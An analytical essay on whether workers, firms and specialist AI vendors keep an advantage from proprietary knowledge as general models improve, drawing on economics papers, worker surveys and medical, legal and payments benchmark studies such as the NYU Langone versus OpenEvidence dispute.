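In chess, a learning system had as many examples as its computers could generate, a clear result for every game and rules that never changed. It also didn't need anyone's permission. Tasks at work often meet only some of these conditions, as is the case for four of the account manager's tasks.

| Task | Enough examples | Feedback on outcomes | Stable conditions | Permission to record |
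|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing a routine reorder | Thousands of invoices | The client orders or doesn't | Prices move slowly | The employer owns the invoices |
| Hearing whether the director means yes | 40 calls | An order follows or doesn't | Until he leaves | The dairy may refuse |
| Handling a recall of faulty lids | About one per client every ten years | Clear, but late | The cause differs each time | Lawyers may object |
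| Finding out who decides after a reorganisation | None yet | Slow and ambiguous | Still changing | Mostly private conversation |

A general model should soon match her on reorders, if it hasn't already. The argument against the optimists depends on the other tasks, which involve things that are rare, change quickly or aren't recorded.

Rarity is the weakest of these defences. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that learning systems can fail on unusual cases, and cite evidence that people keep an advantage in rare medical diagnoses. But if each client has a recall once a decade, 1,000 clients will have about 100 a year. A model trained on all their records would soon have data on more recalls than any account manager has handled. Rarity gives the account manager an advantage only when the event is peculiar to the dairy, or when the clients won't let anyone pool their records.

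Local knowledge keeps its advantage better when conditions change quickly, because old examples can mislead. After a reorganisation, years of emails point to the wrong decision-maker, and the first person to notice has an advantage until someone records the change. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect local decision-making to have advantages in turbulent periods.

They nevertheless think all such exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy. One reason they give is that claims of lasting human superiority conflict with the premise of the book they were writing for, which is about AI that can do all human cognitive work. Their conclusion is therefore partly an assumption. It also overlooks cases where people have better information rather than greater ability.

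Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, draws the opposite lesson from Hayek, that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with the true nature of dispersed information. That claim is too strong for information already recorded in emails or on tape. It is more convincing where employers record the wrong thing. *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Many had chronic illnesses, and she often needed interpreters to speak to them. A model would not learn from a log of appointment times why a good pharmacist had taken longer.

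Better models won't remove the need for permission to use companies' internal records. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for those of Warmly, a startup that had just agreed to a takeover, but its founder turned down that and several similar offers. Fortune (2026) reported on 20 August that a judge had delayed approval of the sale of Spirit's records after a union asked the court to block it unless it protected flight attendants' personal data.

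## The case that the advantage goes to whoever controls access to the knowledge

Warmly's founder could turn down $300,000 for the company's records because nobody else could sell them. A third group of writers thinks the lasting advantage will come from this kind of control. They agree with the optimists that a general model can use almost any recorded knowledge, so they expect expertise to become less scarce. In their view, the advantage goes to whoever decides what to record, who may use the records and whether new ones keep arriving.

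This position implies that, in the four-way comparison, a general model gains a lot from access to the records and little from further training on them. It also implies that the person with the knowledge may not be the one who profits from it.

### Arrow's information paradox

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. Buyers can't tell what it is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

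Suppose the account manager retires and offers to tell her old employer, for $5,000, who really chooses the dairy's suppliers. The employer can't tell whether the answer is worth the money, because it might be the purchasing director, whom everybody already knows about. If she proves its value by naming the plant manager, the employer has the answer and no longer needs to pay her.

The usual solution is to sell the use of the knowledge and keep the knowledge itself. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes employment this way. Expertise stayed with the workers, so firms had to rent it each pay period. For nine years the account manager drew a salary for decisions that relied on the plant manager's influence, and she never had to explain it. Recording undermines this arrangement because it gives the employer a copy of how she works along with the work itself.

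Owners of records can rent them out too. If a general model looks things up in a publisher's archive one question at a time, the publisher can charge for each search and cut off customers who stop paying. Letting an AI lab train on the whole archive is closer to a sale, since the lab can't easily remove what the model has learned and doesn't need further access to the archive to use it.

### Stocks and flows of data

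How much an owner gives up in such a sale depends on how fast the records go out of date. If 5% of the facts about a firm's clients change each month, a rival that copied the client files today would find 54% of those facts still correct after one year and 29% after two. But the way people sound when they agree reluctantly hardly changes, so a company that bought nine years of calls to learn it might never need new ones.

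The BCG consultancy's article *Who Will Win as AI Rewrites Competitive Advantage?* (Nielsen, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) ranks companies' traditional advantages by how much protection they give and how well they will survive AI. BCG expects AI technology itself to stop distinguishing companies within two to three years, because they can all buy the same models. The article puts stock data, expertise and operational excellence among the advantages that used to protect companies well but are now fragile. It rates flow data, trusted relationships, network scale and physical assets as both strong and durable.

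BCG gives examples of these placements but no method for arriving at them. Its example of flow data is Visa, whose network processes more than 257 billion transactions a year. BCG says that Visa's fraud models improve with each transaction, but at that volume one more ordinary transaction can hardly improve them. A better reason to expect the flow to stay valuable is that fraudsters keep changing their methods, so a rival with year-old data would miss the newer frauds.

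The article also warns of "hollowing", in which a company keeps its customers and revenue while a competitor takes the most profitable part of the work. The dairy might stay with the account manager's firm because the plant manager trusts her, but stop paying extra for her expertise on lids because it can get the same advice from a general model.

### What protects a specialist AI product

Mandal and Sinha, in *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape*, a June 2026 paper on Stanford's law school website, seem to contradict BCG by rating expert judgment as the strongest protection of all. They wrote it as a guide for companies that build AI products for one industry, an audience that would like to hear that such businesses can last. Their five protections, from weakest to strongest, are:

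1. **Workflows.** Decagon built the bank Chime's procedure for replacing a lost card into its software, but a competitor such as Sierra could do the same.
2. **Specialised tools and connections to older systems.** The legal products Harvey and Legora have these, though a well-funded rival could match them in time.
3. **Compliance.** Jump turns financial advisers' meetings into records that satisfy their regulators.
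4. **Proprietary data.** Accordance combines a curated library of tax law with the history of each accounting firm's clients.
5. **Embedded judgment.** The product learns from the decisions that expert users make in it.

The disagreement with BCG is smaller than it looks, because the fifth protection depends on customers continuing to let the vendor observe their decisions. If they stopped, the vendor would have only old decisions to draw on. Mandal and Sinha also name a company for each of the first four protections but none for the fifth, and they call such judgment very hard to codify today, so the fifth's place at the top is a prediction.

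Customers may prefer to keep their decisions private. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis is investing $500 million in its own AI system. Mandal and Sinha see such projects as a way for firms to use their client data and collective knowledge. NYU Langone, a hospital group, trained a model on ten years of its own clinicians' notes.

According to Mandal and Sinha, the legal publishers Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer still have strong control over exclusive legal content, but they connect it to other companies' AI products. Anthropic's Claude for Legal, released in May 2026, links to Thomson Reuters and more than 20 other services. Mandal and Sinha also say that products like Harvey can often swap one general model for another. The model seems easier to replace than the content, at least in this market.

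### The codifier's curse

Individual experts are in a weaker position than publishers, because they can hardly do their jobs without showing what they know. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this the "codifier's curse". They express it in an equation for the growth of the knowledge available for automation:

dK/dt = δ(A + K_IP)(T_nm + T_m) + βT_nm

- K is the total stock of such knowledge, A + K_IP, and dK/dt is the rate at which it grows.
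- A is public knowledge, such as scientific papers and models that anyone can download.
- K_IP is knowledge that its owner can keep from others, such as a firm's data, its logs of unusual cases and its fine-tuned weights.
- T_m is the time people spend on tasks that firms already measure and codify.
- T_nm is the time they spend on tasks that firms don't yet measure. In the first half of the equation, both kinds of time include only research and development.
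- δ is the productivity of research.
- β is the capture rate, meaning how efficiently digital systems record what people do.

The first half of the equation describes ordinary research, which takes deliberate effort and builds on what people already know. The second half, βT_nm, is the curse, and it grows whenever experts use their judgment, even if nobody is trying to copy them. Suppose the account manager spends 1,000 hours a year on judgments that no system measures. At a capture rate of 2%, she adds the equivalent of 20 hours of know-how to the stock. If her employer starts taping calls and the rate rises to 40%, she adds 400 hours for the same work and salary.

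Much of this comes from checking AI. An expert who corrects a model's draft or scores its answers produces labelled examples for training the next model. Experts earn their high pay by handling cases the model gets wrong, but once they solve a case on the record, a later model may get it right. If software tells the account manager to chase the dairy for a late August payment and she overrides it with a note about the holidays, the software may make the right decision without her next August.

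Catalini and colleagues describe this as a transfer of wealth from labour to capital, but the worker still knows as much as she did before. Their equation for human experience is separate, and it doesn't subtract what the machines have captured. She loses only her scarcity, much as the typist did in the objection to Collins.

Their equation also doesn't account for captured knowledge going out of date. Suppose recordings of the account manager's work supply 20 new facts about clients each month, and 5% of the facts on file expire each month. The file stops growing at 400 facts (20 / 0.05), when it loses as many as it gains. If she leaves and nobody replaces her, only 216 of the 400 will still be correct a year later. Her employer needs a continuing supply of these facts, so she keeps some bargaining power. She has much less over any general skill in the recordings, because that stays useful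 after she leaves.

### Why one expert's refusal may not help

Experts as a group could protect their pay by refusing to train AI systems. Catalini and colleagues think they won't, because the necessary experience is rarely unique to one person, so if one expert refuses, another will do it for the money. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off.

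Suppose two account managers know much the same things, and training an AI system on either one would reduce each manager's future pay by $50,000. Their employer makes them an offer: if only one agrees to train it, that manager gets $60,000, and if both agree, each gets $20,000.

| Change in her income | Her colleague refuses | Her colleague sells |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | $0 | −$50,000 |
| She sells | +$10,000 | −$30,000 |

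She and her colleague each do better by selling, whether or not the other sells. But if both sell, each ends up $30,000 worse off than if both had refused. The employer can afford to pay one of them $60,000 because the system saves it $100,000 in wages. If she alone had the knowledge, the system would save only $50,000 of her pay, and the employer would have no reason to offer more than that unless the system also brought in new business.

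Catalini and colleagues conclude that the automation of experts proceeds "inevitably". That doesn't follow if an expert has no close substitute, or if experts can make a binding agreement to refuse.

### Workers who hold back

Catalini and colleagues treat the capture rate as a property of recording systems, whereas Cullen and colleagues let workers influence it. In their model, a firm bargains with its workers over pay in two periods, and whatever the workers reveal in the first trains an AI system that makes them easier to replace in the second. Workers who don't realise this reveal everything and earn less later. Those who do hold back, which reduces output immediately and leaves the firm with a worse AI system. Under some conditions, even the firm ends up worse off than if the technology had never existed, so it would gain by committing not to train on its workers' data.

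To see whether people behave like this, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 employed Americans in early 2025. More than 80% said they had knowledge their employer had not documented, in areas such as dealing with clients. Those who watched a video explaining that AI can learn from workplace data scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share what they knew. But when the researchers asked to use their survey answers to develop AI, the video reduced agreement by only about 3%, and most people in both groups said yes. In a newer draft of the same paper, many more workers refused the $10 offer after watching such a video, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. People may guard their data more closely when they are offered money for it.

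The press has made stronger claims. In September, Michelle (2026) reported in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* that workers were withholding expertise from colleagues, and Fast Company gave a figure in *More than a third of workers say they're hoarding expertise*. The figure probably comes from an August 2025 survey of 4,000 people in four countries by Adaptavist, a technology company (*'Quiet cracking' crisis*). In it, 35% of knowledge workers said they were reluctant to share ideas and information for fear that AI would replace them (*Understanding the human cost of digital transformation*). Reluctance to share is weaker than hoarding. The survey also found that 38% were reluctant to train colleagues in their personal strengths, but workers had reasons to avoid that long before AI.

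Their fear is reasonable, judging by what some people who sell these systems say. Adika, whose company WalkMe sells AI software, told Fortune (2026) that a manager could cut a team from ten people to three after an AI system had learned what the team knew. Two of the remaining three would make decisions, and the third would check the AI's work.

In a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times as *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), the journalist Sarah O'Connor argues that workers with hard-to-codify knowledge will have more bargaining power over the next few years than they expect. Employers need their active help, as Ford did when it rehired veteran engineers to improve its automated quality systems. She contrasts this with the method of Frederick Winslow Taylor, who sent managers with stopwatches into American factories to record how people worked.

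Her argument is strongest for work that leaves few records. Call centres, by contrast, have recorded their staff for decades, and Cullen and colleagues report that AI companies often ask for the recordings of the top performers, who may never find out. Even an engineer whose help is essential has the most leverage before the training starts. After that, unless the work keeps changing, the employer needs less of the engineer's help as the AI learns.

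### When withholding can work

Refusing to share knowledge works best when very few people hold it. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals work through simulated problems, such as a client demanding a discount above their approval limit. Software turned their answers into reusable guidance, and the researchers asked for permission to share it. When the guidance was for other professionals, 30 of 31 people agreed. When it was for AI systems, 23 of 30 did. If each expert in a field independently refused a buyer at the rate seen for AI systems (7 in 30), the chance that all of them would refuse would be 23% with one expert, 5% with two and less than 0.1% with five. People with valuable real secrets would probably refuse more often, but the buyer needs only one of them to agree.

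Workers also need an enforceable contract, and in the United States the default rules favour employers. Cullen and colleagues note that the law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data about their work, and materials they produce on the job usually belong to the firm. They cite an OECD survey in which 90% of the American firms that collected such data said workers could not opt out. Actors did better in 2023, when their union won a clause that bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

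The timing of such a contract matters. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that once a worker's expertise is in an employer's AI system, it becomes entangled with company data and obligations to clients. An account manager who resigns would find it hard to take back only her own expertise.

One popular remedy is to let each worker own her data. The Hamilton Project has published a proposal to discourage "expertise theft" by supporting workers' ownership of their capabilities, and 70% of the workers whom Cullen and colleagues asked wanted the right to sell their own data. In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers with this right stop withholding their knowledge but can end up worse off than if there were no AI. If a system trained on nine account managers is as good as one trained on ten, no single manager can charge anything for her recordings. All ten together could demand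 a share of the whole gain, so Cullen and colleagues favour collective ownership. Their model leaves out disagreements within the group, such as whether the best negotiator should get more than the others. Freelancers who agree on a common price can also break antitrust law, and *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) calls for an exemption.

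Firms have more legal control over their records than workers do, but their own staff can weaken that control. In BLOG@CACM's *Stop Training Your Competitor's AI*, Shawn Ogunseye warns that experts are passing their way of thinking to public AI systems, which then share it with competitors. He offers no evidence that this has happened, and it can't happen through training if the provider's terms rule out training on users' chats. Still, 60% of the workers surveyed by Cullen and colleagues said their personal AI accounts contained information relevant to their work. Even a firm that refuses to deal with data brokers may have no control over those accounts.

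Even a complete refusal achieves little if the buyer can learn the same thing elsewhere. The account manager could keep quiet about the dairy's August payments, but nine years of invoices show that it always pays late that month and always in full, and a colleague could ring the dairy to ask why. Warmly's refusal keeps information about its clients and plans out of a general model, but it does much less to stop an AI lab from learning how startups work, because the lab can buy another startup's files.

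## Do models trained on specialist data outperform general ones?

An AI lab gains from buying a startup's files only if training on them improves its models. The same is true of a company that sells a model for one field and trains it on that field's data. That company's lead depends on how much the training adds once a general model can read the same records, which is the gap between b and c in the four-way comparison.

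Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because doctors ask specialist and general products the same questions. Two studies compared them in June 2026 and reached opposite results.

### What further training changes

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after "the dairy has reordered its", a general model assigns "lids" a probability of 0.1. That token adds 2.3 to the sum. If training on packaging firms' emails raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds only 0.5.

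Continued pretraining takes a finished general model and further pretrains it on one field's text. The model picks up the field's vocabulary, facts and phrasing without anyone marking which ones matter. Developers then usually fine-tune it on worked examples, such as patients' notes paired with whether each patient was readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Some developers instead train a model from scratch on a mixture of specialist and general text.

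The computing can be inexpensive. By a common estimate, training takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens of text, that is 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, or about 2,300 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. At $2 an hour, that costs about $4,700. Training a model a hundred times larger on the same text would cost about $470,000. These figures exclude failed runs and the work of collecting and cleaning the data.

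Access to a good starting model is often a bigger problem. The leading labs keep their best models' weights secret, so a vendor must either use whatever tuning service a lab sells or start from a weaker model that anyone can download. Suppose the downloadable model scores 60 on a field's tasks and training on the vendor's data adds 12 points. The product scores 72 and beats a closed general model that scores 68. Six months later, a new general model scores 75. The vendor repeats its training on a new downloadable model that scores 70, but gains only 4 points because that model has already learned much of the same material. The training still helps, but the product now scores 74 and has lost its lead. The lead would have lasted longer if the vendor's data had contained information that nobody else could learn from public text.

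*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones on questions about HIV, except for MedGemma-27B, one of Google's open medical models, which often came second. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities. But the models also differed in age, size and design, so the result doesn't show that medical fine-tuning fails. The damage isn't always serious, either. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma did only slightly worse on non-medical tests than general models of the same size.

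### BloombergGPT and Medprompt

In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text from its own archive and 345 billion tokens of general text. The company set aside about 1.3 million chip-hours for the training. The model beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks.

GPT-4 came out in the same month as BloombergGPT. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that required several steps of arithmetic on a company's reports, while BloombergGPT answered about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, companies and places in financial agreements.

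GPT-4 didn't have Bloomberg's archive, but that hardly mattered because each question included the text needed to answer it. The comparison therefore shows that better reasoning can outweigh training on specialist data. It doesn't show that the archive was useless, since GPT-4 had also used far more computing power. Nobody has published a test of how much the same archive would have improved GPT-4.

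Medprompt, a method that Microsoft researchers published in November 2023, made a similar point without any training at all. As *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes it, the method combined three ways of prompting a general model:

1. For each new question, software picked out similar solved questions and put them into the model's input as examples.
2. The examples included chains of reasoning that the model had written itself.
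3. The model answered each question several times with the multiple-choice options in a different order, and the software combined the answers.

Prompted in this way, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. Microsoft had an interest in this result because it was OpenAI's largest investor. But *OpenMedLM* later found that prompting could also beat fine-tuning with open-source models on medical questions.

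Medprompt used specialist data by including solved exam questions in the model's prompt, without changing the model's weights. This method suits exam questions because a few similar examples help the model a lot, and the underlying medicine is already in public text.

### OpenEvidence and UpToDate against general models

By 2026, specialised medical AI tools were commercial products. OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI answers them from a clinical reference work that many hospitals already pay for. According to Axios (2026), the assumption that specialised models would beat general ones gave OpenEvidence and its peers potential protection against competition from companies like OpenAI.

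A team at NYU Langone, the New York hospital group, challenged that assumption in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. It compared the two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in three tests:

- 500 questions from MedQA.
- 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians. Three general models acted as judges and decided by majority.
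- 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's own secure version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them.

The third test also included the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, for a total of 1,800 ratings. Dennstädt reports the scores in *Medicine*.

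| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real clinical queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not included | not included | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The margins vary a lot. Claude got only three more questions right than OpenEvidence on MedQA, but the gap between them on HealthBench was more than 14 points. On the real queries, the specialised products did about as well as a free search feature not designed for doctors.

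According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, physicians who rated the same answer often gave it different scores, but those scores were within one point of each other at least 89% of the time. However, each system's average is based on 300 ratings, and all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. No significant difference was reported between the systems in harmful content or made-up facts.

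UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the real queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. Whether its answers were weaker depends on how the raters treated refusals. If they scored each refusal 1 out of 4, its remaining answers averaged about 3.7, which is as good as any other model's. If they left refusals out of the score, its answers were weaker. Either way, a doctor may prefer a refusal to a poor answer.

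OpenEvidence's problems seem to go beyond communication, although the NYU team concluded that its weakness was communication and not knowledge. Its lowest mark was 2.84, for clarity, but if the overall score gives the four qualities equal weight, the other three averaged about 3.4, still below the general models' overall scores. When physicians explained their low marks, 12 of the 33 complaints about missing safety-critical information concerned OpenEvidence. These explanations were optional, so the count is only a rough guide.

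### The dispute over the study

The peer reviewers had already raised most of the scientific objections. The first version of the study, the preprint *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only MedQA and HealthBench. Both are public, so the general models may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI also created HealthBench, on which one OpenAI model graded the answers and another came first.

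The team replied by pointing to the real clinical queries, which were unpublished, so no model could have trained on them, and which physicians had graded. The team also replaced the single AI judge on HealthBench with a panel of three. One reviewer still objected to AI models judging one another and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The team then agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as its main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

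That was the right decision, judging by the HealthBench scores. OpenEvidence scored 74.3% in the preprint and 62.6% in the published study, even though the team graded the same answers both times. A change in the grading can apparently move a score by about as much as the gap between some of the products. Reusing the answers also put OpenEvidence at a disadvantage, because they dated from September 2025 and the general models' answers from February 2026. The team did collect new answers from both clinical tools for the real queries.

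Style also affects the physicians' ratings, which is a weakness. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that general models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. The NYU team chose not to match the length or format of answers, reasoning that doctors have to read whatever format a product gives them. That choice is reasonable for deciding which product to buy, but it is a flaw when judging which system knows more.

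How the team obtained the answers may matter more. It typed its questions for the clinical tools into a browser but sent those for the general models through an API, a direct connection between programs. A website's hidden instructions and length limits can change the answers. The team said it had to use the browser because the clinical tools offered no public API.

OpenEvidence went much further than the reviewers, accusing the researchers of bias and demanding a retraction and a public apology in a letter to *Nature Medicine*, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for API access to power an in-house medical AI and that "this paper coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed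 its interests according to the rules, but he declined to comment further.

If OpenEvidence's account is true, readers should have known about the request. It could have influenced the team's choice of products and questions, but hardly the ratings of physicians who didn't know which system had written an answer. Oermann's consulting work for Google, whose model led two of the three tests, could also have affected those choices but hardly the ratings. Vishwanath and colleagues disclosed that work in the preprint.

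EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that OpenEvidence also called the data "contaminated", partly because the team had not released the real queries. Keeping the queries private stops developers from training models on them, but critics can't check them either.

### A study with the opposite result

Later in June, OpenEvidence won a larger test. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week. Without seeing the systems' names, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, choosing the better answer or calling a tie.

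Feng and colleagues scored each system by its wins minus its losses, as a percentage of its comparisons. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence's largest lead, +39, was on source quality. In comparisons with Claude alone, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy 38% of the time, and many of the other comparisons were ties.

OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, emailed the survey and paid the physicians. However, none of the researchers works for the company, and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation, and about half of those were registered users of its product.

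Feng and colleagues checked some of the ways this could have biased the result. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account still preferred its accuracy, though less strongly than users did (+23 compared with +34). Longer answers tended to get higher ratings, but OpenEvidence was rated higher even when its answer was shorter. General models used as judges also mostly ranked OpenEvidence first, though they disagreed with the physicians about the order of the rest. These checks make it unlikely that loyal users or long answers explain the whole lead, but they can't rule out that the few physicians who replied were unusual.

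The two studies may disagree partly because each took questions from doctors who had chosen the product that won. The NYU queries came from doctors who had chosen to ask GPT, and Feng and colleagues' queries came from doctors who had chosen OpenEvidence. Doctors may well ask the two products different things. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies also used HealthBench questions and still disagreed. On those, Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy by +14.

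That leaves the graders, the form of the comparison, the age of the systems and how they were accessed. Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence through its API, and there is some evidence that this raises scores. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested some clinical products both through an API and by hand, and the answers collected by hand scored lower in every case. The two sets of tests were run on slightly different dates, so updates to the products could explain part of the difference.

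Wu and colleagues' main results on safety, in a 2026 revision of the paper, also favour specialised products. Safety is a common argument for specialisation. Wasi (2026), for example, argues in *Position* that large general models are a poor match for biomedicine because mistakes there are so dangerous. Wu and colleagues took 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and asked physicians to rate 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. They then tested 20 prominent language models and four widely used clinical tools that retrieve medical sources.

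The models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test. The four clinical tools made the fewest severe errors, and as a group they beat the four best general models however the researchers worded the instructions.

The prompt's wording did change the size of the lead. Asking for complete advice improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, probably because those tools already contain careful instructions. Having several general models review one another's work also helped. Some of the apparent medical specialisation is therefore good instructions, which a competitor could write without specialist data.

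None of these three studies isolates the effect of specialist training. OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't publish how their systems work, and both rely heavily on retrieval. In the two June studies, the general models could search the web, so they had access to much of the same public medical literature, though not necessarily to subscriber-only articles. A win for OpenEvidence could come from its sources, its search software, its instructions or its trained weights. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization", and people outside the company probably can't be more specific.

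### How long a medical lead lasts

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced a model called Darwin and said it had answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly in the company's own test. On the same questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, according to Healthtech Analytics' *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Darwin beat Claude by two questions, a gap so small that MedQA is no longer useful for distinguishing the best systems.

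OpenEvidence also reported that Darwin led on three harder benchmarks. Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, which tests expert-level reasoning, and 87.2% on Wu and colleagues' safety benchmark, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Outsiders have had little chance to check these results because only approved partners and researchers can use the model.

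A test in Polish in the same month had mixed results. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports 150 simulated consultations in which each system had to question the patient before deciding. Doctorina, a specialised clinical system, gave the correct diagnosis as its first choice in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for eight physicians. It also had the highest diagnostic score of any AI system, followed by the general model Kimi K3. But Claude Opus 5, another general model, was best at planning tests and treatment, narrowly ahead of Doctorina and Kimi.

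A specialised medical product can evidently keep up with general models, and sometimes stay ahead, if its maker keeps rebuilding it. That differs from the advantage of owning knowledge that others can't get. Nearly everything in these tests is codified medical knowledge, and most of it is public.

### A model trained on hospital records

NYU Langone's researchers reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of data. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models called Lang1, trained on 80 billion tokens from the hospital's patient records and 627 billion tokens from the internet. The models had 100 million to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Four of the researchers, including Oermann, also worked on the study that OpenEvidence attacked.

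They tested the models on decisions that hospital managers care about. From 668,331 patient notes they built five tasks:

- predicting whether a patient will return within 30 days
- predicting whether a patient will die within 30 days
- predicting how long a patient will stay
- coding a patient's other illnesses
- predicting whether an insurer will refuse to pay

The measure was AUROC, which for readmissions is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who wasn't. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. Without task-specific training, both general and specialised models scored between 36.6% and 71.7% on four of the five tasks, and did better only at predicting deaths.

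Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples of each task. The 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%. It also beat general models without fine-tuning, up to 671 times its size, by 1.66% to 23.66%.

A general model without fine-tuning could read the note in front of it but had seen no examples of what happened to earlier patients, so its poor score is partly due to a lack of information. A fine-tuned general model had seen such examples and lacked only the years of other notes used in the specialist model's pretraining. The smaller gain of roughly 4% to 7% is therefore the better estimate of what continued exposure to hospital records adds. Most of the improvement on these tasks came from fine-tuning, which any owner of the records can apply to a general model.

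A large general model might close some of the remaining gap if it could look up similar past patients and their outcomes. The tests covered only models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the lead over late-2026 models is unknown.

The hospital model did well because clinical notes differ from medical textbooks. They are full of abbreviations and copied passages, and they reflect how doctors record a case in practice. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that PubMedGPT, a model trained on published medical research, failed to beat much smaller models trained on clinical notes, so medical knowledge alone was not enough to read the notes well. An insurer's decision to pay depends even less on medicine and more on the insurer's habits, which no textbook contains.

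However, Lang1 also worked well on patients from another health system, so the patterns it learned from private records must largely apply elsewhere. A developer of general-purpose models could train on notes licensed from a few other hospitals and capture most of the same patterns. NYU Langone will keep its lead only while other hospitals are unwilling to license their notes or the law prevents them from doing so.

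### Law, payments and coding

The legal AI company Harvey gained a lead from specialist training and then lost it. In 2024, Harvey and OpenAI built a custom version of GPT-4 with further training on case law, and lawyers preferred its answers to the ordinary GPT-4's 97% of the time. In May 2025, Harvey reported that seven general models now beat its original system on BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks that Harvey designed. It began offering Anthropic's and Google's models alongside OpenAI's. Both results come from company-run tests. They fit the pattern in medicine, because most court decisions are public and general models can learn from them too.

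Payments are the clearest contrast. Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, announced in 2025 that it had trained a model on tens of billions of transactions. Stripe said the model raised its detection of "card testing", in which criminals try out stolen card numbers with small purchases, from 59% to 97% at large customers. The company again made the comparison itself, and it compared the model with its own earlier system, so the result does not show how well a general model would do with the same transactions. But no general developer has those transactions, and Stripe receives new ones every second, so its advantage lies in the flow of data, whichever model uses it best.

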